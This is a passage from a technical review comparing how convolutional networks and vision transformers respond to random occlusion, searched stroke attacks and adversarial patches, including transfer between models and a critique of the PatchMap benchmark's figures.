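van Woerden and colleagues describe the architectures as comparable under most contiguous occlusions, a group in which they include the bars and the grid. Their figures support this only for the sliding edge. The transformers lead by 4.5 to 10.6 points with the bars and by 8.6 to 15.6 with the grid. Each test was run once on roughly 540 images, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the gaps under rain and snow are too wide to be chance.

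Training can matter nearly as much as architecture. When van Woerden and colleagues kept the visual part of one large transformer fixed and trained only a new final layer on the vehicles, its score under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. Some of the drop comes from dividing by a higher starting accuracy, but with 30% of the image covered, the retrained model was also less accurate in absolute terms (43.1% against 49.1%).

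Scattered occlusion is harder than solid occlusion for transformers too. Kassaw and colleagues compared Swin with people on objects behind grey boxes, grids and slanting lines. Swin did about as well as people under heavy occlusion by solid boxes, but worse with grids and lines, by about 9 points at the highest level of occlusion. In a second test, the gap between Swin and people was larger when the occluding dots were at most 4 pixels wide than when they were 8 or 16. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that an occluder smaller than a token corrupts the token without removing it, leaving few tokens clean. Searched attacks use strokes only two pixels wide, which fall within this more harmful range.

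### What a black square adds

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that the square used to occlude part of an image can itself influence a classifier's answer, in addition to hiding what lies beneath it. They use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by how an experimenter marks a region as missing, rather than by the loss of the region.

One study removed 16 by 16 pixel squares from ImageNet photographs and recorded two models' predictions. With half the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which are reasonable descriptions of a picture full of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when the squares least relevant to the object were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions bore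 little relation in meaning to the original ones.

The other model, a small vision transformer called ViT-S, kept its predictions until many more squares were missing, and when a prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old. Part of this difference comes from how the squares were removed. For ViT-S, Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the missing squares, which is possible because a transformer accepts any number of tokens. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the missing squares had to be filled with something. The removal method can't explain the whole difference, because Naseer and colleagues blacked out pixels for both families and still found a large difference.

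Blacking out the same pixels may therefore affect convolutional networks and transformers differently. A black square has sharp edges, and a convolutional filter responds to them as it would to edges in the scene. If the squares align with a transformer's patches, no token contains such an edge, and attention can give the blank tokens little weight. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the squares blacked out, the bias shrank considerably, while similar retraining made little difference to ViT-S. Training with Random Erasing probably gives similar but weaker protection.

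An experiment by King and colleagues that varied the colour of the occluding lines supports this reading. Standard convolutional networks did significantly better when the lines matched the object or the background than when they were black, although the lines hid the same share of the object in each case. Colour made little difference for transformers and newer convolutional networks. Black lines therefore do some harm to older networks beyond the effect of hiding part of the object.

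ResNet-50's results under two kinds of black occlusion differ in the same way. Its accuracy fell to chance in the PatchDrop test when half the image was removed, but it classified 54% of Kassaw and colleagues' images correctly when black boxes covered more than half of the object. The second test was easier because it had only 23 classes and used a fine-tuned model. Its boxes were also solid, and solid boxes create far fewer false edges than scattered squares covering the same area.

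Missingness bias can also distort comparisons of where models are weak. Jain and colleagues used LIME, a tool that switches regions of an image off in many combinations and scores each region by its effect on the model's answer. When they varied the colour of the "off" regions, ResNet-50's top-scoring regions agreed hardly better than random choices. Removing those top regions also changed ResNet-50's answers no faster than removing random ones. When they deleted tokens from ViT-S, removing its own top regions changed its answers fastest, removing those of an identical model trained from a different random start came second, and removing ResNet-50's had little effect. The last result could mean that the two architectures depend on different regions, but the black squares had already distorted ResNet-50's scores so much that they may not have shown what it depends on.

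### From sampled occlusions to searched strokes

All the tests so far placed occlusions without using the output of the model under attack. A searched occlusion uses that output to choose the location. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2016 method by Fawzi and Frossard as one of the first attacks that needed no gradients. The method sampled occlusions with the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a random change, accepts it if it helps, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It did not optimise the content of the occlusion, so it was an occlusion attack in the strict sense.

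Croce and colleagues' own method is simpler. The program changes the position or colour of some altered pixels at random and keeps the change only if it lowers the margin

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{r \neq y} f_r(x')$$

where $f_y$ is the logit of the true class and the second term is the highest logit among the others. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong. The random changes become smaller as the search goes on, so the early steps explore and the later ones refine.

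Using 50 scattered pixels in extreme colours, 0.1% of the image, this search left a VGG-16 wrong on 98.2% of images and a ResNet-50 wrong on 95.8%. These figures include images the models already got wrong. Fifty pixels hide practically nothing, so the new failures must come from what the pixels add.

Patch-RS searches for the position and texture of a single square. IMPACT, an attack that Yang and colleagues published in 2025, evolves several irregular patches and their content. Both are adversarial patch attacks in the sense used here. Gupta and colleagues' attack, STROKE, lies between these and plain occlusion. It adds and later replaces thin rectangles, each in a single random colour.

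### Success rates on seven classifiers

The table shows STROKE's results at a nominal 2% coverage, with up to 10,000 queries on each of 500 images. Gupta and colleagues' averages count every failed search as 10,000 queries, so a few failures can dominate them. The last column gives the average for successful searches alone, calculated by subtracting the failures.

| Model | Family | Success rate | Average queries | Average queries, successes only |
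|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 100% | 176 | 176 |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 100% | 180 | 180 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 98.4% | 796 | 646 |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 99.6% | 653 | 615 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 95.2% | 1,131 | 684 |
| Swin-B | transformer | 98.4% | 780 | 630 |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 99.8% | 592 | 573 |

Transformers have both the lowest search success rate and the highest below 100%. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B have different rates despite sharing a layout, while ResNet-50 and Swin-B have the same rate. The query counts do not group by architecture family either. The search defeats VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 quickly, while its successes against the other five models take between 573 and 684 queries on average. ConvNeXt and DeiT withstand random occlusion much better than DenseNet-121, but this delays the search by only a few hundred queries.

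The search tries 25 candidates per stroke and takes 176 queries on average, so VGG-16 typically fails after about seven strokes. These strokes are 24 by 2 pixels each and together cover at most 0.7% of the image.

The other two attacks reach similar success rates. At 2% and 10,000 queries, IMPACT succeeded on 96.4% of images for ResNet-50, 95.2% for VGG-16 and 95.0% for ViT-B/16, according to figures Gupta and colleagues took from the IMPACT paper. They ran Patch-RS themselves, and it succeeded on 92.4% of images for ResNet-50, 96.5% for DenseNet-121, 94.3% for ViT-B/16 and 95.6% for DeiT-B. In these runs, the two transformers took at least about twice as many queries as the convolutional networks (2,915 and 3,607 against 1,557 and 1,387). This difference may come from the set-up rather than from transformers better resisting a single compact patch, because the IMPACT paper reports only 1,524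 queries for Patch-RS on ViT-B/16.

STROKE's main advantage over the other attacks is speed. On ResNet-50 it took 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 0.77 for Patch-RS and 22.53 for IMPACT.

### Colour, shape and the amount of search

When Gupta and colleagues allowed only white strokes, the success rate fell from 98.4% to 95.2% on ResNet-50 and from 95.2% to 91.4% on ViT-B/16. This is the part of their work closest to plain occlusion, and it shows that free choice of colour is not essential, although removing it triples the failures on ResNet-50 and nearly doubles them on ViT-B/16. White strokes may also do more than hide parts of the image, since their pattern could itself suggest a class.

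The targeted attacks more strongly suggest that coloured strokes add false evidence. The program picks one of the 999 wrong classes at random and searches for strokes, now 6 pixels long, that make the model predict that class. It succeeded on 43.0% of images for ResNet-50, 80.0% for VGG-16 and 70.8% for ViT-B/16. Hiding 2% of a dog might well make a model confuse one breed with another, but it seems unlikely to produce a randomly chosen class so often. The order of the models also changes, as ViT-B/16 resists the untargeted attack slightly better than ResNet-50 but is much easier to push towards a chosen class.

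The shape of the marks matters little. With circles, ellipses or shorter rectangles of roughly the same area, the success rate stayed between 93.0% and 99.4% on ResNet-50 and between 96.0% and 97.6% on ViT-B/16. Squares of 6 by 6 pixels had the lowest success rate on ResNet-50, and an ellipse had the highest on ViT-B/16. These differences are so small that they are at most weak evidence that the two models are more vulnerable to different marks.

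The amount of search matters more at low coverage. With strokes of 18 by 2 pixels and a nominal coverage of 1%, a search that only added strokes succeeded on 64.0% of images for ResNet-50, while one that could also replace strokes succeeded on 84.6%. At 2%, the rates were 95.6% and 99.4%. The gain at 1% comes from better positions and colours for the same number of strokes.

### What near-total success can establish

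Gupta and colleagues infer a shared vulnerability from these rates, but separate searches on each model can establish only common susceptibility. A simple calculation shows how little near-total success requires. Suppose that one in a thousand randomly drawn occlusions is fatal to a given model on a given image. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent draws is fatal is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

with $q = 0.001$. For 700 draws this is about 50%, and for 10,000 it is above 99.99%. Two models with entirely unrelated weak places would therefore both fail on practically every image. STROKE needs even less, because it builds on partial successes. If each added stroke lowers the probability of the true class by a fifth, seven strokes take it from 0.95 to 0.20, although none of them would have changed the answer alone.

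Success rates close to 100% also hide differences between architectures. A model with ten times as many fatal occlusions as another would have the same success rate and differ only in the number of queries the attack needs. Comparing architectures would require a much lower limit on coverage or queries, so that the attack often fails.

A further weakness is that the nominal 2% is a batch average. Suppose 80% of the images fail early, with an average of 0.5% of their pixels covered. The remaining images can then reach an average of 8% before the batch average reaches 2%, unless a separate limit on the number of strokes stops the process first. The last few points of a 98% or 99% success rate may therefore depend on images with far more than 2% covered.

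Patch-RS limits the area on every image and still succeeds on more than 92% of them for both families, so their common susceptibility does not depend on this loophole. But Patch-RS optimises a texture. The white strokes have a plain colour but a loose limit, and Gupta and colleagues tried them on only two models. These attacks do not include a searched occlusion in one plain colour, with a strict limit per image, tested on a range of convolutional networks and transformers. Such an attack would probably succeed on most images too, because the rates fell so little with white strokes, but perhaps not on 98%.

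### Surviving a random half and failing at a chosen 2%

It may seem contradictory that DeiT-S is right on 70% of images with half the squares gone, while strokes over a nominal 2% defeat its larger sibling DeiT-B on 99.8%. But the two figures answer different questions. The random test measures how often a typical occlusion causes an error, and the search asks whether any permitted occlusion does:

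$$\Pr_m\big[F(x \oplus m) \neq y\big] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_m \mathbf{1}\big[F(x \oplus m) \neq y\big]$$

A model can do very well when squares are hidden at random and fail completely when a search chooses which ones to hide. If a model tolerates random loss, this shows that an image usually contains several sets of clues, each enough to identify it, and that random loss seldom destroys them all. A search can target the few places where occlusion most easily disturbs the model's answer.

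The strokes also work differently from removing squares. DeiT-B divides an image into 196 squares, and a stroke of 24 by 2 pixels at a random place and angle touches about three of them. Twenty-one strokes therefore touch nearly sixty squares and leave about 70% of the image's squares entirely clean, more than remained in the random test with half the squares removed. So the model does not fail from a general lack of visible content. Either the strokes fall on the content it depends on most, or they add misleading marks to tokens that still look meaningful and so receive attention, where a blank token would not.

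How much each of these contributes is unknown. Testing each model on images with the same number of strokes, in the same colours but placed at random, would separate the harm done by coloured lines in general from the harm done by their position. For an older network such as ResNet-50, the harm from coloured lines in general could be considerable, given how badly it performs when black squares cover parts of the image that hardly matter.

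## Whether an occlusion or patch found on one model fools another

Searching for harmful occlusions on each classifier separately can't show whether two classifiers fail under the same ones. That requires testing an occlusion or patch found on one model against another, and few such transfer tests exist. They suggest that transfer is partial and usually better between related models, but hardly any of them distinguish a weak spot the models share from the general harm of covering part of an object.

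### Strokes carried from one network to another

Gupta and colleagues took the images altered using each model and tested them on the other models, counting any change in the other model's prediction as a success. They plot the success rates in three matrices, one for a mix of common architectures, one for convolutional networks alone and one for transformers alone. In the text, they call transfer "moderate" between related convolutional networks and "comparatively lower" between convolutional networks and transformers, but they don't describe transfer between transformers.

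A single rate in such a matrix is hard to interpret without random strokes for comparison. Comparing two sources on the same target is more informative, since the target's fragility is the same in both cases. If strokes found on DenseNet-121 fool ResNet-50 more often than strokes of about the same area found on ViT-B/16, ResNet-50's fragility can't explain the difference.

A successful search takes about seven rounds of adding or replacing a stroke on DenseNet-121 and about 27 on ViT-B/16, so images altered on ViT-B/16 probably carry many more strokes. In this example, the difference strengthens the case for a shared weakness, because the strokes from DenseNet-121 would do more harm while covering less of the image.

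### Why the stopping rule lowers transfer

The untargeted search stops once the source model fails, so its strokes are barely enough to fool that model. A target model that is weak in the same places may take slightly more to fool.

Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the margins by which the right class leads the runner-up on the unaltered image, for source A and target B. Suppose that each stroke lowers B's margin by a fraction $\alpha$ of what it takes from A's. The search ends when A's margin is used up, so B fails only if

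$$\alpha\, m_A > m_B$$

With equal starting margins and $\alpha = 0.9$, the two models respond to almost the same strokes, yet an occlusion that only just fools A does not fool B. Suppose both margins start at 6 and each stroke lowers A's by 1 and B's by 0.9. The search stops at the seventh stroke, when B's margin is −0.3 if that stroke counts in full, or 0.6 if the search can stop on a smaller last step. In practice, such small overshoots produce some transfer, as does the variation of $\alpha$ and the margins between images. At $\alpha = 0.6$, B would still have a margin of 1.8 after seven strokes and would fail at the eleventh if the search continued, well within the twenty-one strokes that make up 2% of the image.

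The rule also makes transfer asymmetric. Suppose model A starts with a margin of 4 and model B with 8, and each stroke lowers the margin by 1 on the model it was chosen on and by 0.6 on the other. A search on A stops after five strokes, which leave B with a margin of 5. A search on B stops after nine, which take A from 4 to −1.4. The strokes found on B therefore fool A, but those found on A don't fool B, even though each model is equally sensitive to the other's strokes. Low transfer from a model with a small margin to one with a large margin is therefore poor evidence that the two have different weak places.

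A small physical experiment by Gupta and colleagues fits this account. They photographed altered images with a phone from 20 cm away, without tilt, and classified the photographs with a ResNet-50. Their attack succeeded on 99% of the digital images and 46% of the photographs. IMPACT, the attack with irregular patches, succeeded on 85% and 52%. If the strokes had pushed the network far past the point of error, careful photography would probably have undone fewer of the successes. But a camera also blurs lines two pixels wide, which alone might explain the drop.

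A search could easily leave more margin by continuing after its first success. Gupta and colleagues' program can already keep improving the strokes this way for targeted attacks. Adding the option for untargeted attacks would let a researcher plot transfer against the source model's remaining confidence. If two models share weak places, transfer should rise steeply as the search continues, and faster than it does when the extra strokes are placed at random.

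### Why hiding the object raises transfer

The opposite error arises because every competent classifier relies on the object itself. If the object fills a fifth of the image, strokes covering 2% of the image hide about 2% of the object when scattered evenly, but about 10% when a search places them all on the object.

This inflates transfer most for target models that handle clutter poorly, while the stopping rule distorts the results most when the source model is fragile and the target is robust. The two errors therefore don't cancel predictably. Two other studies avoid the stopping rule by fixing in advance how much of the image to cover and choosing where to cover it based on what one network relies on.

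### Discs over another network's important pixels

In *Design of Kernels in Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Sun, Ozay and Okatani (2015) compared an ordinary convolutional network with one whose 3 by 3 filters keep only seven of their nine weights, in a roughly hexagonal shape. They chose 1,249 validation images that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they took the one or five units in a network's last pooling layer that contributed most to the score and traced their contribution back to individual pixels. They then selected 1% to 10% of those pixels and covered each with a disc 5 pixels in radius. Each disc contains about 80 pixels, so the covered area could be much larger than the selected share.

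Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure with a VGG network as the source and tested all the occlusions on both of their own networks. The table gives the share of images each target got wrong under black discs, calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Network that chose the pixels | Square filters, one unit | Square filters, five units | Hexagonal filters, one unit | Hexagonal filters, five units |
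|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square filters | 41.2% | 65.4% | 32.9% | 56.2% |
| Hexagonal filters | 38.7% | 63.7% | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| VGG | 38.3% | 55.9% | 31.4% | 47.7% |

Occlusions transfer almost completely between the two closely related networks. With five units, pixels chosen on the hexagonal network make the square one fail on 63.7% of images, compared with 65.4% for pixels chosen on the square network itself. The failure rate depends more on which network is being tested than on which of these two the pixels were chosen on, since the hexagonal network fails less often with every set of discs. Discs in random colours give similar results.

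VGG's occlusions do less harm, especially with five units. This may be because VGG depends on different parts of the object, or because its discs hid less, since the covered area depends on how large a region each network's units respond to. Sun and colleagues did not test the same number of discs at random positions on the object. Their result could therefore mean that both networks depend on the same details, or only that each network located the object and the discs hid a large part of it.

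### Transformers and convolutional networks tested on each other's regions

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran a similar test across the two families in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They used iGOS++, an algorithm that searches for the regions whose removal most lowers a model's confidence and whose return most restores it. It produces a map of 28 by 28 cells for each image. They made maps for the first 5,000 validation images on one model and tried them on the other models.

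In the deletion test, the program gradually covers the image, starting with the cells the map ranks highest, and records the model's confidence after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against covered area, so a low score means that confidence fell early. If confidence fell in proportion to the covered area, the score would be 0.5. The table shows the scores with a plain grey fill, the version closest to occlusion. Scores are best compared along a row because the models differ in overall confidence.

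| Model tested | Regions from VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S | Distilled DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.131 | 0.117 | 0.131 | 0.098 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 0.105 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.203 | 0.204 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Swin-T | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.155 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| DeiT-S | 0.219 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.195 | 0.138 | 0.133 |

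Regions found on a model nearly always harm it more than regions found on another model, but whether the two models share a family (transformer or convolutional) makes little difference. Swin-T loses confidence at the same rate whether the regions come from DeiT-S, also a transformer, or from any of the three convolutional networks. Regions from Swin-T harm ConvNeXt-T more than regions from either older convolutional network do. Only DeiT-S shows the expected pattern. Swin-T's regions harm it more than the convolutional networks' regions do, but only by about 0.02.

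Regions found on the distilled DeiT-S (last column), a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, harm each of the other five models more than regions transferred from any other model do. They even harm ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S slightly more than those models' own regions do. The algorithm evidently doesn't always find a model's worst regions, so part of the difference between two sources reflects how well the search worked on each.

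Jiang and colleagues also ran a control that the stroke experiment lacks. They trained several copies of the same architecture from different random starts and tested the copies on each other's regions. These results are best compared with their main set of scores, where a blurred copy of the image replaces the covered pixels. Swin-T scores 0.129 on its own regions, 0.161 on average across copies of Swin-T, 0.222 on DeiT-S's regions and 0.232 on ResNet-50's. DeiT-S scores 0.127 on its own regions, 0.168 across copies, 0.204 on Swin-T's regions and 0.231 on ResNet-50's.

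If the averages across copies include each copy's score on its own regions, the true values between copies would be nearer 0.18 and 0.19, still below the scores for any other undistilled architecture in the comparison. Changing the architecture therefore affects which regions a transformer depends on, beyond the effect of retraining. Switching to a convolutional network rather than another transformer adds comparatively little to the difference.

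ResNet-50 behaves differently. Jiang and colleagues included three versions trained with modern recipes, and regions found on Swin-T harm them about as much as regions found on one another. They score between 0.194 and 0.210 on Swin-T's regions and between 0.191 and 0.202 on each other's. Regions from DeiT-S harm them less, with scores of 0.221 to 0.240.

None of these tests covers random parts of the image, but earlier results with random squares allow a rough estimate. DeiT-S kept about 88% of its accuracy with a random half of the image blacked out. Even if its accuracy dropped to zero beyond that point, the area under its accuracy curve would be 0.44, about twice its deletion score on a convolutional network's regions. So covering those regions harms DeiT-S far more than covering random ones.

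We can't draw such a conclusion for ResNet-50. The much steeper losses of older convolutional networks under random removal give an estimated area of only about 0.15, and ResNet-50's scores on other models' regions are hardly lower, at 0.105 to 0.145. The estimate mixes accuracy with confidence and black squares with grey ones, so it is too rough for interpreting small differences, but it shows how much the missing baseline matters for the older networks.

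Jiang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, starting from a blurred image and revealing the highest-ranked regions first. A high insertion score means that a few regions are enough to restore the model's confidence. Swin-T scores 0.82 on VGG-19's regions and 0.79 on DeiT-S's, while VGG-19 scores only 0.72 on Swin-T's. Jiang and colleagues infer that older convolutional networks use fewer features, most of which the newer models use too. If so, an occlusion found on a newer model may hide details that VGG-19 does not use, though it may still fool VGG-19, which handles occlusion poorly in general.

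### Gradual and abrupt loss of confidence

Two models may depend on the same part of an object and still react differently when it is hidden. To study this, Jiang and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 49 squares and looked for the smallest sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the model's confidence when the rest of the image was blurred. The sets were similar in size, averaging 7.3 squares for ResNet-50 and 8.0 for Swin-T.

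They then removed squares from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the original confidence. ResNet-50 had about 297 per image and Swin-T about 7,268. They call Swin-T compositional, meaning that each missing part lowers its confidence a little. They call ResNet-50 more disjunctive, meaning that it can be confident from any of several small combinations but loses confidence quickly when one of them is incomplete. With a grey fill instead of a blurred one, the difference shrinks from a factor of about 24 to about 6, so the blurred fill accounts for much of it.

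Jiang and colleagues traced most of the effect to normalisation, the step that keeps a network's internal values in a steady range, rather than to attention. ConvNeXt-T has no attention but still had 5,360 such sets. Older convolutional networks usually use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map separately, while transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales across the maps. Replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation cut the number of sets from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt-T with small filters, and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin-T with small attention windows.

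This could help explain why strokes transfer poorly between the families. A few strokes over a crucial part might make a ResNet-50 fail at once, ending the search, but only slightly lower a Swin's confidence. The poor transfer would then come from how fast the models lose confidence, even if they share the same weak places, and partly from a design choice unrelated to attention. This is a conjecture, because Jiang and colleagues did not attack their models with searched strokes, but their networks with exchanged normalisation would be well suited to testing it.

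### Textures that work on one family

A patch attack may transfer between models because both are vulnerable at the patch's position or because its texture pushes both towards a wrong class. The texture's effect is less certain to transfer, because an optimiser with access to one model's gradients can fit the texture to details peculiar to that model.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the families under direct attack. They trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-S, so that training could not explain any difference between the two. They optimised patches separately for each model and image, over up to 10,000 steps. Each patch was 16 pixels wide and covered exactly one of DeiT's tokens. The table gives the share of images misclassified, out of about 19,600 that both models had classified correctly before the attack.

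| Number of patches | Share of the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-S, a transformer, was easier to mislead than ResNet-50 with an optimised square, but it did better when Gu and colleagues applied ordinary corruptions to randomly chosen squares. With 96 of the 196 squares corrupted, DeiT-S failed on 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 on 18.2%.

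Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can give little weight to a damaged token but can also be drawn to an optimised one. To check this, they measured where each model's gradient was concentrated. The gradient indicates which pixels currently affect the answer. A single patch covers 0.5% of the image, but it contained 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-S, compared with 0.42% on ResNet-50. The largest gradient in the image was inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.17% for ResNet-50.

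These success rates are for direct attacks, not transfer, but the mechanism suggests that patches this small should transfer poorly. A texture that fools DeiT-S by attracting attention has no comparable mechanism to exploit in a ResNet-50. In the other direction, DeiT-S may give little weight to a texture tuned to convolutional filters. Gu and colleagues did not use patches made without access to the target model, or one patch for all images, because such patches succeed on very few images when they cover a single token. So a patch this small seems to need a texture fitted closely to the model and the image. A larger patch hides more of the image and has more room for a texture that several models would mistake for the same object.

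### Patches for person classifiers

*Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% on four transformers and concludes that adversarial patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. These rates are much higher than expected from Gu and colleagues' reasoning, but they probably don't measure transfer in the sense used here.

Cools and colleagues adapted a method for making patches that hide people from convolutional object detectors. They replaced the detector's loss with one based on the classifier's probability for "person", and they list a separate number of optimisation steps for each transformer, between 3,024 and 5,328. This implies that they optimised a new patch directly against each transformer, although their introduction describes patches made on a convolutional detector, YOLOv5, and moved to transformers. The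 rates therefore measure how well the method works on transformers, not how well a patch made on one family fools the other.

The task also differs greatly from ImageNet classification, because Cools and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers to decide only whether a picture shows a person. They cropped their pictures from larger photographs with a 15% margin around each object, so the person usually fills most of the frame. In the tests, they placed the patch at random and scaled it to between 30% and 60% of the image size. The patch covers 9% to 36% of the area if "size" means width, or 30% to 60% if it means area. Either way, it can hide much of the person, which a 2% occlusion could not.

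Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random-noise patches to future work, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from the optimised texture. The success rate also includes any people the model would have missed without a patch. This makes little difference for three of the models, which recognised more than 99% of people before the attack. For the fourth, based on DINOv3, they report a recognition rate of 68.6% in one place and a pre-attack accuracy of 94.2% in another, so the 65.17% success rate against it is hard to interpret.

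The spread of the results is still of interest because all four are ViT-B/16 models that differ mainly in their pretraining. The version pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection failed on 40.04% of people, the one pretrained on ordinary ImageNet on 66.40%, and the original DINO on 99.97%. The ranking is uncertain because each model had only one run and the numbers of steps were unequal. But a range of 60 points within one design makes it risky to treat any single transformer as representative of its family in a transfer test.

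Cools and colleagues show one case of a patch transferring between two of these transformers. They optimised the patch on the ImageNet-21k version and pasted it into a photograph, which lowered the ordinary ImageNet version's probability of "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%. This was a single photograph, and a patch of random noise in the same place might have hidden the person too.

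## Where in the image the weak places lie

A patch's position, as well as its texture, affects whether it fools a second model. Kimhi and colleagues isolated the effect of position by pasting the same few patches at thousands of places in each image. They mapped only one convolutional network this way, so any argument about other architectures must rely on how the networks work and on smaller experiments.

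### A map of fatal positions on ResNet-50

The PatchMap benchmark, released in August 2025, uses ten patches from an existing collection. Its makers had optimised each patch to make several convolutional networks predict a particular wrong class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". PatchMap pastes a patch at every second pixel across and down, on a grid of 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, and records ResNet-50's prediction and confidence each time. It does this with patches 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide.

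The table gives the results for two patches. A position is fatal if placing the patch there makes ResNet-50 misclassify an image it otherwise classifies correctly.

| Patch | Width | Share of the image | Images with at least one fatal position | Average largest fall in confidence | Success at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 0.62 | 39% |
| Plate | 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 0.60 | 19% |
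| Plate | 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 0.45 | not given |
| Guitar | 50 pixels | 5.0% | 94% | 0.71 | 32% |
| Guitar | 25 pixels | 1.2% | 82% | 0.62 | 19% |
| Guitar | 10 pixels | 0.2% | 71% | 0.48 | not given |

The success rate of a randomly placed patch equals the average share of positions that are fatal. For the large "plate" patch this is 39%, so on many images the weak area must cover a large part of the picture. Halving the patch's width halves this share, but the proportion of images with at least one fatal position falls only from 84% to 79%. The headline range of 69% to 94% also refers to images with at least one fatal position among thousands, so it indicates little about how weak places are distributed.

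Of the two large patches, "plate" succeeds more often at a random position, but "guitar" has at least one position where it succeeds on more images. The map of weak places therefore depends on the patch's texture as well as the model, and a different patch could produce a different map for the same ResNet-50.

### Checking PatchMap's figures

A 10 by 10 patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%, not about 2% as the paper states. The smaller area makes the 69% success rate at the best position more striking.

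A larger discrepancy is in the amount of data. The design requires 50,000 images, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, or about 19 billion placements. Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million. They attribute the difference to batching and to leaving out placements that would extend beyond the frame. But batching only speeds up the work, and leaving out those placements reduces the total by only about 22%. The placements they ran would fill about 11,000 complete maps, but they describe 1.5 million files. The stated release size of 1.5 gigabytes also looks too small, because it allows one kilobyte per file and a full map of labels and confidences takes about 75 kilobytes before compression.

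The percentages in the table may still be sound. If the runs covered only these two patches, each combination of patch and size would have nearly 1,900 images, with a sampling error of about one percentage point. But the paper does not identify the images, and a user who expects maps for the entire validation set may not find them.

Kimhi and colleagues also describe consistent "hot spots". They define a map of success rates averaged over images, the same quantity as $W_F(u,v)$ above, but do not show one in their figures, so it is unclear whether the hot spots stay at the same place in the frame or move with the object.

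The part of the design most relevant to comparing architectures is a cross-model matrix. It would take positions found on model A and test them on model B with the same patch, so that only the position carried over. Version 1 has maps only for ResNet-50, and the paper does not report the matrix. The planned version 2 would add ViT and ConvNeXt and contain 6.5 billion entries, about a third of what the original design requires for one model. No paper with results from version 2 seems to have appeared yet.

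### Placing the patch on the object

PatchMap tests one simple patch-placement rule on several classifiers. The rule uses a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel of an image to a kind of object or to the background. Kimhi and colleagues took the network's background probability $g_b$ at each pixel, computed $S = 1 - g_b$, and placed the patch where the sum of $S$ beneath it was highest. The rule needs no access to the classifier, so every classifier gets the patch at the same position in each image. The table gives the success rates of the 50-pixel "plate" patch.

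| Model | Random position | Best of four fixed positions | Position chosen by segmentation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% | 7 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36% | 31% | 39% | 3 points |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% | 6 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% | 7 points |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% | 6 points |

All five models are convolutional. On the four standard ones, placing patches by segmentation gains an average of 6.5 points over random placement, not the 8 stated in the paper. The stated gain of 13 points over the fixed positions is correct. Across three patches, two sizes and most of the models, segmentation did better than random placement in all 25 comparisons, by between 2 and 7 points. The effect is therefore probably real, but small.

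The gain from using segmentation to place the patch is especially small compared with the gain from using the best position. On ResNet-50, the large "plate" patch succeeds on 39% of images when placed at random, 46% when placed with segmentation and 84% at its best position. For "guitar", the figures are 32%, 36% and 94%. Some of the remaining gap is luck, since the best position is chosen from thousands of tries. Some may be due to the segmentation network, which learned only the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC, while ImageNet has 1,000. Even so, knowing where the object is seems to give an attacker only a small part of the benefit of a full search. Kimhi and colleagues' example maps are consistent with this, since most of the worst positions lie on the object but much of the object is not especially vulnerable.

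The fixed positions do worse than random ones in 24 of the 25 comparisons, assuming one entry of 0.9 is a misprint for 0.09. The paper describes the fixed positions as offsets from the centre but doesn't give the distances. The result is expected for centred objects if these positions are near the corners, but hard to explain if they are near the middle.

Results from other attacks differ on how much placement matters. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that optimising the placement of patches that worked on several architectures significantly improved their success. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), which used partly transparent patches, found no advantage in placing them over the pixels most important to the model. Its patches generally did best when the placement rule was the same during optimisation and testing, so a patch optimised for random positions may gain little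 from a carefully chosen position.

### Whether models rely on the same regions

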